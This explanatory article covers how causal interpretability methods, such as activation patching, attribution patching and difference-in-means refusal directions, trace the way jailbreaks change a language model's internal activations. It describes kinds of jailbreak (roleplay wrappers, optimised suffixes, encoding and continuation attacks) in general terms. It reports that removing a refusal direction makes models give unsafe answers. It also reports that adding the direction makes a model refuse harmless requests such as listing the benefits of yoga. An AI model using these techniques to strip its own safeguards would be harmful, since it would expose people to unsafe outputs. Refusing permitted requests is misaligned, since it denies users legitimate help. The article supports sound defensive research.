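# How causal interpretability methods trace jailbreaks from changed activations to harmful outputs

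## What a jailbreak changes inside a language model, and what makes evidence causal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a harmful request that it refuses when asked directly. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the jailbreak can change the reply only by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. Causal interpretability methods alter some of these activations while the model runs and measure how the reply changes. Researchers use these methods to find which of a jailbreak's many internal changes produce the harmful answer, and by what route. This requires access to the model's internals, so most experiments use small open-weight models, often with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

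### From the request to the first word of the reply

Chat software first places a user's request in a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens. Some mark who is speaking, and others mark where a turn begins or ends. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests models with each kind removed. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each one.

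That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update for one layer, leaving out some normalisation steps. In simplified notation it is:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(ℓ) is what its feedforward part, the MLP, adds. An attention head gives a weight to each token position up to the current one and copies in a mix of information from those positions according to the weights. The MLP transforms each position separately. Because every layer adds to the stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus all the layers' contributions. A researcher can therefore remove or replace a single contribution and run the later layers on the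 changed stream.

Information moves only forwards through the text. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that, of the template tokens, only those after the user's request can therefore hold information about it. These are the assistant-start tokens, which introduce the model's reply. At the last of them, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks the first output token. It then appends that token to the text, and the process repeats.

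Developers add refusal late in training. A model first learns to predict the next token in large amounts of web text, then goes through post-training. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual post-training methods as fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting model follows instructions but refuses those that break its developer's rules.

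The change a jailbreak makes can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared aligned and unaligned models token by token on harmful requests. Most of the difference was in the first few output tokens, where aligned models favour openings such as "I cannot". Even an unaligned model is likely to continue safely once its answer starts that way. The first token is therefore informative and takes little compute to measure, and many experiments measure little else. It is still a proxy for harm, since a reply can open without a refusal and contain nothing harmful.

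### Kinds of jailbreak

Roleplay jailbreaks state the request openly but surround it with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) calls this surrounding text a wrapper. An optimised suffix is a string that a search algorithm assembles, token by token, to raise the probability of a harmful answer. Paraphrase attacks reword the request, sometimes using a second language model to propose and refine the wording. Encoding attacks write the request in a cipher or in a language that safety training covered poorly. Continuation attacks make the harmful answer look as if it has already begun, so that the model only has to continue it.

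*SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025), a survey of causal work on jailbreaks, repeats two standard explanations. Under competing objectives, training to continue text and follow instructions favours an answer, while safety training favours refusal. Under mismatched generalisation, the model learned to handle some kind of text in pretraining but never learned to refuse in it, as encoding attacks clearly illustrate. Continuation attacks fit the first explanation. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies an unusually clean example, in which the refused prompt and the jailbreak differ only in where one short instruction is placed. Both explanations concern training and don't identify which computations inside the finished model determine whether it answers or refuses a given prompt.

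### The jailbreak as a perturbation

Researchers can study any jailbreak by comparing two runs of the same model. In the refused run, the model processes the plain harmful request, and in the jailbroken run, it processes the jailbreak version. The request means the same in both, the weights are identical, and the researcher can fix the rule for picking tokens. Any difference between the replies must then come from the added or altered text, which affects the replies through the activations.

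Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a researcher can run the same sentence through a model under any intervention, whereas a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave that patient untreated.

Different attacks first change the activations at different positions. An optimised suffix comes after the request, and information only moves from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the request's tokens are the same in both runs and differ only after it. A persona placed before the request changes the request's activations as well. Paraphrase and encoding replace the request's tokens, so the two runs no longer line up token by token. The assistant-start tokens are the same in all these cases, which makes them a convenient place to compare runs.

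A more serious difficulty is that a wrapper changes much besides the model's tendency to refuse. For instance, it makes the prompt longer and may make it more like fiction. To control for this, Chowdhury and colleagues write a benign counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic, form and requested output, and run both with and without the wrapper. If the wrapper shifts an activation equally for both, the shift probably reflects the wrapper's general effects. They analyse only requests that the model refuses without the wrapper, since a jailbreak cannot reverse a refusal that never occurred. They also score harmful compliance separately from the absence of a refusal.

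### Differences, probes and interventions

Differences in activations are the easiest thing to show. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares jailbreak and benign prompts across eight models and reports differences in hidden states and attention patterns. These differences may help detect attacks, but they provide little evidence about causes, because differently worded prompts nearly always produce different activations, and most of the differences may not affect the answer.

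A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label from an activation, such as harmful or harmless, or refused or answered. High accuracy shows that the activation contains information about the label, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of the method.

A probe can predict refusal accurately from part of an activation that has no effect on refusal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first records whether the prompt contains a persona. Later layers use only the second, and the model refuses when it is high. A researcher collects 1,000 harmful prompts, half of them plain and half with a persona. The model refuses all 500 plain prompts and 10 of the 500 with a persona. A probe that reads only the first number, and predicts refusal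 whenever there is no persona, is right for 990 of the 1,000 prompts, or 99%. But changing the first number would not change any reply, because later layers don't use it. It predicts refusal because adding a persona changes the first number and, separately, lowers the second.

Something close to this happens in real models. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' representations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about the same for models trained on a mix of tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when the models started from random ones.

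An intervention changes an activation and lets the rest of the computation continue. Researchers can delete part of the activation, add something to it, or replace it with the activation from another run, which is called activation patching. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used deletion to test a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the model's activations into features, which are interpretable directions learned by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Then they ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

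Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the team removed. Deleting equally large sets that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. When the team ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The probe was therefore a poor guide, though still of some use. Although the task was a one-word judgement of truth rather than a jailbreak, the result counts against a shortcut that Zhao and colleagues describe. Because testing every neuron takes too much computation, they fit a classifier that predicts safety outcomes from activations and treat the size of each neuron's weight as a sign of its causal influence. Such weights can suggest where to intervene, which is also how Barez and colleagues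 recommend using probes, but only the intervention can confirm that a neuron has the influence its weight suggests.

Deleting information may have no effect even if the model uses it, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same output by another path. Positive results also support only limited claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, while a successful intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. Neither establishes that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for a new kind of jailbreak.

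Joshi and colleagues are also wary of claims about what would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak, and call such counterfactuals largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This conflicts less than it seems with the point Vig and colleagues make about rerunning the same sentence. A researcher who reruns the jailbreak with one activation altered learns what that alteration does on that prompt, but the rerun gives no reason to expect the same effect on other prompts.

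### Total, direct and indirect effects

Once researchers can intervene on activations, they can ask how much of a jailbreak's effect passes through a given one. The terms they use, "direct effect" and "indirect effect", come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. Vig and colleagues give the example of a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin affects the disease too, so the drug has both a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron, attention head or layer corresponds to the aspirin.

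Let p be the plain request, j the jailbreak, and Y(x, z) the output score when the model runs on prompt x with one chosen activation set to the value it would take on prompt z. The score might be the logit of a compliant opening minus the logit of a refusing one, so a higher score means the model is closer to answering.

The total effect is the change in the score when the jailbreak replaces the plain request and everything else follows:

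TE = Y(j, j) − Y(p, p)

The direct effect is the change when the jailbreak replaces the plain request but the chosen activation keeps its refused-run value:

DE = Y(j, p) − Y(p, p)

The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays plain and only the chosen activation takes its jailbroken value:

IE = Y(p, j) − Y(p, p)

Vig and colleagues also divide each difference by the baseline score, because their scores varied a great deal between sentences. The logic is the same. Some invented scores show how the effects behave:

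| Prompt | Activation from the refused run | Activation from the jailbroken run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −4 | −3 |
| Jailbreak | −2 | +4 |

The total effect is 8, the direct effect 2 and the indirect effect 1. The remaining 5 appears only when the jailbreak text and the jailbroken activation occur together. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that definitions like these guarantee that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total only in linear models, and language models are not linear. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects still came close to summing to the total for gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and described this as surprising, but the same may not hold for jailbreaks.

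*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) defines the direct effect so that the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect. It measures the direct effect with the activation held at its jailbroken value, which here gives 4 − (−3) = 7. Adding the indirect effect of 1 gives the total of 8. The direct effect now includes the interaction. If the researcher instead puts the refused-run activation into the jailbroken run, the score drops from +4 to −2, a change of 6. The same activation therefore has a measured effect of 1 or 6, depending on which run the researcher edits.

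The meanings of "direct," "indirect" and "total" effect also vary between papers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the component, rather than the prompt, as the cause. A component's direct effect is what reaches the output without passing through later layers, and its total effect also includes everything those layers do in response. The *indirect* effect of a prompt through a component, as Vig and colleagues define it, therefore corresponds to what *The Hydra Effect* calls the *total* effect of changing that component.

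### What the methods try to find out

Jailbreak researchers use these tools to study where an intervention can change the output, what the activation there represents, and how its effect reaches the output. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a researcher may find a layer where replacing the activation restores refusal and still not know whether that activation encodes the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or something about the persona. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing a model towards refusal tends to produce refusals without reversing its judgement of whether the request is harmful.

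Tracing the route from changed activations to a harmful output is even harder. Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism, and that an intervention can produce the expected behaviour through a path the model does not normally use. To trace the route, researchers have to study components smaller than whole layers. Chowdhury and colleagues replace the outputs of attention modules, MLPs and individual attention heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then test how the effects depend on later computations.

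## Swapping activations between a refused run and a jailbroken run

A researcher can trace a jailbreak with activation patching by copying an activation from the refused run into the jailbroken run and checking whether the model moves back towards refusing. The result depends on which run the researcher edits, how they measure the output, and what they replace the original activation with.

### The procedure

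Two guides set out the practice that had developed by 2024: Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Applied to a jailbreak, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the plain request and store its activations.
2. Run it on the jailbreak and record the output.
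3. Run it on the jailbreak again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the stored one.
4. Let the rest of the model compute as usual from the changed activation.
5. Measure how far the output has moved from that of the jailbroken run towards that of the refused run.

A site is one component at one layer and, usually, one token position. Repeating steps 3 to 5 for every site of interest maps where patching can change the output. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, then using that coarse map to choose which smaller components, such as heads and neurons, to patch. A residual-stream patch replaces everything the model has stored at the patched position, so *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which uses such patches to study how a model changes during training, cannot identify which information in the vector mattered.

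Vig and colleagues used this kind of swap in 2020 to study gender bias. Zhang and Nanda credit Meng and colleagues with a 2022 variant called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues studied how models recall facts, such as the city a landmark is in. They added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name so that the model stopped answering correctly, then put stored activations back to see which ones restored the correct answer. Many researchers now use "causal tracing" for any patching sweep across layers and positions.

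Papers use the term "source" in opposite ways. In *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-specialists, the "source" prompt supplies the activation. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), which compares refusal under different post-training methods, the "source" prompt receives it. Readers of a patching result therefore need to check which run the researchers edited.

### Denoising and noising

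Denoising copies activations from the refused run into the jailbroken run to test which ones restore refusal. Noising tests which activations from the jailbroken run break refusal when copied into the refused run. It measures the indirect effect as Vig and colleagues define it. The names come from experiments in which one prompt was "clean" and the other "corrupted".

Denoising and noising the same site can give very different results, as an invented example shows. The score here is the logit of a refusing first token minus the logit of a complying one, so a higher score means the model is closer to refusing. The score is +4 in the refused run and −2 in the jailbroken run, a gap of 6 points. Denoising site A raises the jailbroken run's score from −2 to +2.5, recovering 75% of the gap. When the same site is noised, the refused run's score falls only from +4 to +3, or 17% of the gap.

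Site A seems important in the first test and unimportant in the second. Two redundant refusal routes would explain this, one through A and one through another site, B. The jailbreak has turned both routes off, so turning A back on is enough to restore most of the refusal. In the refused run both are on, so when the researcher turns A off, the route through B keeps the model refusing.

If the model needs both routes to refuse, the asymmetry reverses. Turning A on has little effect while B is off, but turning A off stops the refusal. If the effects of the two routes on the score simply add, both tests give the same result. The table gives scores for each arrangement. In all three, the score is −2 with both routes off and +4 with both on.

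| How the routes combine | Score with only A on | Score with only B on | Denoising A recovers | Noising A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | +2.5 | +3 | 75% | 17% |
| Both are needed | −1.5 | −1 | 8% | 83% |
| Their effects add | +2.5 | −0.5 | 75% | 75% |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first two arrangements as OR and AND gates. Real models do have OR-gate redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect*, which found that when researchers disable a component, others make up for about 70% of its lost contribution. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the third arrangement, which it calls an ADDER gate, and classifies connections by which test finds them. Those that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find are additive. The two tests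 need comparable cut-offs, because otherwise an additive connection can pass one test, fail the other and be misclassified. Most of the circuit-finding methods the paper reviews use noising alone, so they tend to miss redundant routes.

For jailbreaks, the choice of direction also depends on which behaviour the researcher wants to explain. If either of two routes can produce a refusal (an OR gate), a jailbreak must disable both to make the model comply (an AND gate). A researcher who copies jailbroken activations into the refused run one at a time may find no single change that makes the model comply, even if the jailbreak works entirely through those two routes. Denoising, which here means copying refused activations into the jailbroken run, would find each route because restoring either one brings back the refusal.

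Chowdhury and colleagues patched activations in both directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that patching reduced harmful compliance much more than it increased it. When they copied the outputs of three attention heads from runs without a fictional scenario into runs with one, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points. The reverse swap raised it by only 20.5 points. They also patched three heads in an earlier layer, chosen for their response to the wrapper's task and output instructions, which lowered compliance by 29.5 points in the first direction and raised it by 1.2 points in the reverse.

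Redundant routes would produce this pattern, but so could the team's method of counting each reply as either complying or not. Suppose the model refuses whenever its refusal score is above zero, and a site with no backup adds 2.5 points to that score. Denoising the site raises the score from −2 to +0.5, so the model switches to refusing. Noising it lowers the score from +4 to +1.5, so the model still refuses. The score changes by 2.5 points both times, but counting replies shows a complete effect for denoising and none for noising.

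#### Sufficient and necessary

Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain it. Whether an activation is sufficient or necessary depends on the rest of the run. In the first row of the table, A is sufficient to restore refusal when everything else comes from the jailbroken run, but it may not be sufficient under a different jailbreak that also disables something later in the route.

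Sufficiency is also easy to show late in the model. Copying the refused run's whole residual stream into the jailbroken run at the last assistant-start token, after the final layer, always reproduces the refused run's first token, because the model computes that token's logits from that vector alone. This doesn't show where the refusal arose, because a later activation already contains the effects of everything that fed into it. Successful denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the mechanism, whereas noising can find components throughout it.

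Null results can also mislead, because patching an activation may change little even when the behavior depends on it. In the second row of the table, denoising A recovers only 8%, although A is necessary for refusal. A null result therefore does not by itself show that the relevant information is elsewhere, which is the usual reading and the one *PatchLens* gives.

### What to measure

The logit difference is the most common measure for a first sweep. Researchers usually rescale it so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the other run's score:

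recovery = (patched score − jailbroken score) / (refused score − jailbroken score)

In the example, this is (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.75. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* calculates this kind of normalised difference from each model's most probable refusing and complying tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures because it is roughly linear in the residual stream, so each component's contribution adds a roughly fixed amount to the score.

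A patch can also raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model. If the damaged model has no preference between the two tokens, the score goes from −2 to 0, which appears to be a 33% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. If the patch really restores refusal, the refusing token's logit should rise.

Measuring effects in probability distorts their sizes. If the two tokens in the example share all the probability, the probability of refusal is 98% in the refused run and 12% in the jailbroken run. Denoising brings it to 92%, so the patch appears to recover 93% of the gap rather than 75%. Noising brings it to 95%, so the patch appears to remove 3% of the gap rather than 17%. This makes the asymmetry larger, although nothing inside the model has changed.

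Measuring probability can also hide components that work against a behaviour. Zhang and Nanda looked for attention heads that affect how GPT-2 small completes sentences containing two names. One head that pushes against the right name stood out when they measured logit difference but not when they measured probability. The right name had an average probability of only 3% before patching, so patching could lower that average by at most 3 percentage points. Similarly, when a jailbreak has reduced the probability of refusal almost to zero, patches that push the model further towards compliance have almost no measurable effect on that probability.

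The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares entire next-token distributions rather than two chosen tokens. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two are identical. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, use it to measure how close a patched jailbroken run comes to the refused run, partly to avoid choosing particular tokens. But changes in tone or wording unrelated to refusal also affect KL divergence.

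In most experiments, all three measures cover only the first token of the reply. This can mislead when a successful jailbreak's reply begins with the same word as the refusal of the plain request, because the measures then have almost nothing to recover. Kumar and Ahuja found this overlap in 102 of 1,018 cases for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B, mostly with a few kinds of jailbreak. In one case, the model opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. In another, the reply began with the Roman numeral "I", which matched the "I" of "I cannot".

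Some researchers score a whole phrase. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how readily the model would produce "I'm sorry" after each patch. Some patches scored well but led to replies beginning "I'm happy". For example, suppose a patch raises the probability of "I'm" from 1% to 90%, while the probability that "sorry" follows stays at 10%. The probability of the phrase rises ninetyfold, from 0.1% to 9%, but the model still follows "I'm" with something else 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore separately marked the patches that produced a full refusal.

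The most direct measure of harm is a judgement of the full reply. Chowdhury and colleagues generate replies with and without each intervention and report the change in the percentage labelled as harmful compliance. This takes far more computation than reading one set of logits, doesn't detect changes too small to alter the label, and depends on the judge. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring and consider yes-or-no measures more suitable for confirming a result. Kumar and Ahuja roughly follow this pattern, using first-token measures in their main experiments and then an automated grader to assess full replies for 50 of the jailbreaks on Llama.

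### What to put in the activation's place

The choice of replacement activation determines what a patch tests. If the activation comes from a closely matched prompt, the experiment tests only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a sentence about the Colosseum. Patching from the same sentence in Italian finds where the model represents the language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds where it handles the landmark.

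Swapping activations between a harmful request and a harmless one shows where the model represents the difference between them, including whatever leads it to refuse. To see where a jailbreak's changes matter, researchers can swap activations between the harmful request and its jailbreak version. Many experiments make only the first comparison, which can identify places where a jailbreak might interfere with refusal, but researchers still have to test whether a given jailbreak does so.

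Replacing an activation with zeros needs no second prompt, but it removes everything the activation does, including its role in producing grammatical English. Zero also has no special meaning inside a model, and later layers may never receive an activation of zero in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a dataset average slightly better. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses such an average in models that accept images as well as text. It replaces each candidate neuron's activation with that neuron's mean over safe queries and measures the drop in the probability of refusal. For comparison, it does the same to 300 neurons outside the candidate set.

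Meng and colleagues created the corrupted run by adding noise to the input. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another suitable word of the same token length, and found that the two methods could identify different components. When they patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps.

Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the model more broadly. In the two-name task, certain heads in GPT-2 small normally gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a word swap, the heads behaved the same way with the names exchanged. After noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the full logit difference after a word swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore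 recommend word swaps wherever the prompts allow them.

Researchers can also replace the activation with noise as a control. *Copying Before Suppression* uses a random vector rescaled to the length of the activation it replaces, which disrupts the site without importing information from another prompt. If random vectors change the output as much as the stored activation does, the result is evidence of the disruption's effect rather than of anything the stored activation contains.

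### When the prompts do not line up

Patching relies on each site in one run having a counterpart in the other. Counterparts are easy to find when two sentences differ by a single word, but often hard to find for a jailbreak. If the plain request is 15 tokens long and the jailbreak is 400, the jailbreak's 200th token has no natural counterpart. Researchers have four main ways to work around this, and each limits what the result can show.

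#### Minimal pairs

The first is to choose prompts that line up. Hu and colleagues wrote 40 pairs of harmful and benign requests that shared a structure but differed in a key word, such as a weapon in one prompt and a food in the other. They copied activations from the harmful run into the benign run and recorded where this produced a refusal. To combine pairs of different lengths, they counted positions from the key word. Patching the tokens before the key word served as a check. These tokens are identical in both prompts and so have identical activations, and patching them had no effect, as expected.

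Hu and colleagues also patched three neighbouring layers at a time. This makes effects easier to detect but harder to assign to one layer, because a strong result is evidence about the layers acting together. In one set of tests by Zhang and Nanda, the largest effect from patching a window of neighbouring layers was 1.4 to 1.75 times as big as the largest effect from summing separate single-layer patches.

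Leong and colleagues relaxed the requirement by pairing each harmful request with an unrelated harmless one of the same token length. They built a separate set of pairs for each model because tokenizers split text differently. Matching the lengths was enough to compare the effects of patching the whole request and patching the template tokens after it, measured by the probability of compliance. However, tokens at the same position in the two requests still have no particular relation to each other.

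The drawback of minimal pairs is that they usually contain no jailbreak. They pair harmful requests with harmless ones, so researchers can use them to study refusal under ordinary conditions. Deng and colleagues study an exception, a jailbreak that changes only where one short instruction is placed.

#### Shared template tokens

The second solution is to keep the real jailbreak and patch only where the prompts match. Chowdhury and colleagues swap activations at the assistant-start tokens, pairing them by their order in the template. These activations can reflect anything in the wrapper that affects the reply.

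Swapping activations at the assistant-start tokens avoids arbitrary matching, but it cannot locate earlier steps. If the swap restores refusal, at least part of the jailbreak's effect passes through those tokens at that layer. The effect could have begun at the persona, the request or the template tokens themselves.

#### Resampled tokens

Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip the plain request's token activations to match the jailbreak's length, then pair the two sequences in order. Pairing the request tokens at random worked about as well. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that many of the request's tokens carry similar safety information, so it wouldn't matter much which one is used. If so, a successful patch is evidence that the jailbreak token needed that kind of information, but not that it corresponds to the particular request token that supplied it.

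#### Averages

The fourth solution is to average activations over many prompts and patch in the mean, so individual prompts don't need to match. But averaging removes whatever was specific to one request, and patching the mean into an unfamiliar position may disrupt the model.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied a continuation attack on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply. Replacing the residual stream at the start of the reply with the mean for harmful requests restored refusal in 100% of cases. As a control, Kwon used the mean for benign requests instead, and this also restored refusal in 100% of cases, at every layer. The first result is therefore not strong evidence that the attack works by removing information about harm, since either replacement broke the continuation and the model then refused. A narrower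 change, adding only the direction that separates harmful from benign requests, restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same length. This effect is smaller, but it is better evidence that harm information matters.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a new run for every site. A model with 32 layers reading a 200-token prompt has 6,400 residual-stream sites, and patching each attention head separately multiplies that number. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron sites for a 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training.

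Let a be the activation at a site in the run the researcher wants to edit, and a′ the activation that would replace it. Let Y(a) be the output score as a function of that activation, with the rest of the model responding as usual. The exact effect of the patch is Y(a′) − Y(a). For a small change, a function is close to a straight line, so:

Y(a′) ≈ Y(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇Y(a)

Here ∇Y(a) is the gradient, which gives the change in the score per unit change in each number of the activation. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Subtracting Y(a) from both sides gives the estimate:

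estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇Y(a)

Suppose the activation has only two numbers, (1, 2) in the jailbroken run and (3, 1) in the refused run, and the gradient in the jailbroken run is (0.5, −1). The difference is (2, −1), so the estimated effect of denoising is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 logits. One backward pass gives the gradients for every site, so the researcher only has to repeat this calculation for each one. The prompts still have to line up, because each activation in the jailbroken run must have a matching one in the refused run to replace it.

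The estimate fails when the score doesn't change roughly linearly between the two activations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a simple example of a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The output changes by 0.993 between the two ends, but the gradient at the flat end is only 0.034, so an estimate made there is too small by a factor of about 29.

Attention often causes this problem. The softmax function that turns attention scores into weights is almost flat when a weight is close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the score barely affects the weight, even though the full patch might change it completely. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a related case in which several positions carry the same useful information. Reducing attention to one increases attention to the others, so the output hardly changes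 and the gradient is close to zero even though the information matters.

Redundant refusal routes flatten the score in the same way, because when both routes are active in the refused run, slightly weakening one makes little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates of noising miss OR gates completely, and gradient estimates of denoising miss AND gates completely.

Kramár and colleagues found that sites can also be missed because of near-cancellation, where a component's direct and indirect effects almost offset each other. Suppose a component's direct effect on the score is +3 and its effect through later layers is −2.7, for a true total of +0.3. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, a tenth of the true value. To reduce such errors, they repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time,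 then average the absolute values of the results. For flat attention, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it, which takes less computation than two extra forward runs.

Taking the gradient at a point between the two activations also helps. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that gradients at the midpoint give estimates close to the exact effect at the answer-readout site. On mirrored sets of prompt pairs, the usual estimate's error is about twice as large and in the opposite direction. Integrated gradients extend this approach by averaging gradients over several points between the two activations.

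For jailbreaks, Kumar and Ahuja compared estimated and actual changes in KL divergence for 28,000 patches in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlation was 0.81, with the largest errors at layer 3, the earliest they tested. This is encouraging, but each patch changed the activation only along a single feature's direction, and a linear estimate is more likely to be accurate for a small change than for a full replacement. The method had also selected these patches for their high estimated effects, so the comparison provides little information about important sites that the estimate missed.

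Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to rank sites, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly, which removes false positives. To look for missed sites, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large any overlooked effect could be.

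## Refusal and harmfulness as directions that jailbreaks shift

Researchers can edit an activation along only one direction, which is a much narrower change than patching the full residual stream. Kwon did this with the direction that separates harmful from benign requests. Research on jailbreaks has concentrated on two directions, one linked to whether the model refuses and the other to whether the request is harmful. Researchers disagree about whether all jailbreaks succeed through the same internal change.

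### Difference in means

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. The researcher runs a model on n harmful requests and m harmless ones, records the activation at one layer and token position, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful average:

r = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ h(yⱼ)

Here h(xᵢ) is the activation for the i-th harmful request and h(yⱼ) is the activation for the j-th harmless one. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual requests and keeps what differs consistently between the two sets. The result, r, is the difference-in-means vector.

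Suppose an activation has only two numbers, which average (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference between these averages, r, is (3, 4), which has length 5. An activation's component along r measures how far the activation extends in that direction. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the activation and r entry by entry, adds the results and divides by the length of r. The harmful average has a component of (15 + 20) / 5 = 7, and the harmless average has a component of (6 + 4) / 5 = 2.

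Researchers test the direction by adding it and by removing it. Adding r to the harmless average moves it from (2, 1) to (5, 5), the harmful average. If the model now refuses harmless requests, the direction can cause refusal. Removing the component along r leaves only the part of the activation at right angles to it. Both averages become (0.8, −0.6), so later layers no longer receive any difference between them from that site. If the model stops refusing harmful requests, its refusals depended on that component.

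Removal sets the component to 0, whereas an average harmless request has a component of 2, so removal doesn't put the model in the state that a harmless request would normally produce. The vector r also contains every average difference between the two sets of requests. If the harmful requests mention chemicals more often, r will point partly towards chemicals, so the name a researcher gives to such a direction is a hypothesis about what it represents.

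### Adding and removing the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to get a candidate vector for each combination of layer and assistant-start token. They then used 32 more requests of each kind to choose one vector per model, based on how well each candidate removed refusals, how well it caused them, and how little else it changed.

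The team had picked each vector because it passed these tests, so they needed new requests for the final evaluation. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When the team removed the component along the chosen vector, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. The team then added the vector while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga and responded that yoga could be dangerous.

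The team scored the replies to harmful requests by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using a separate classifier to judge whether each reply was unsafe.

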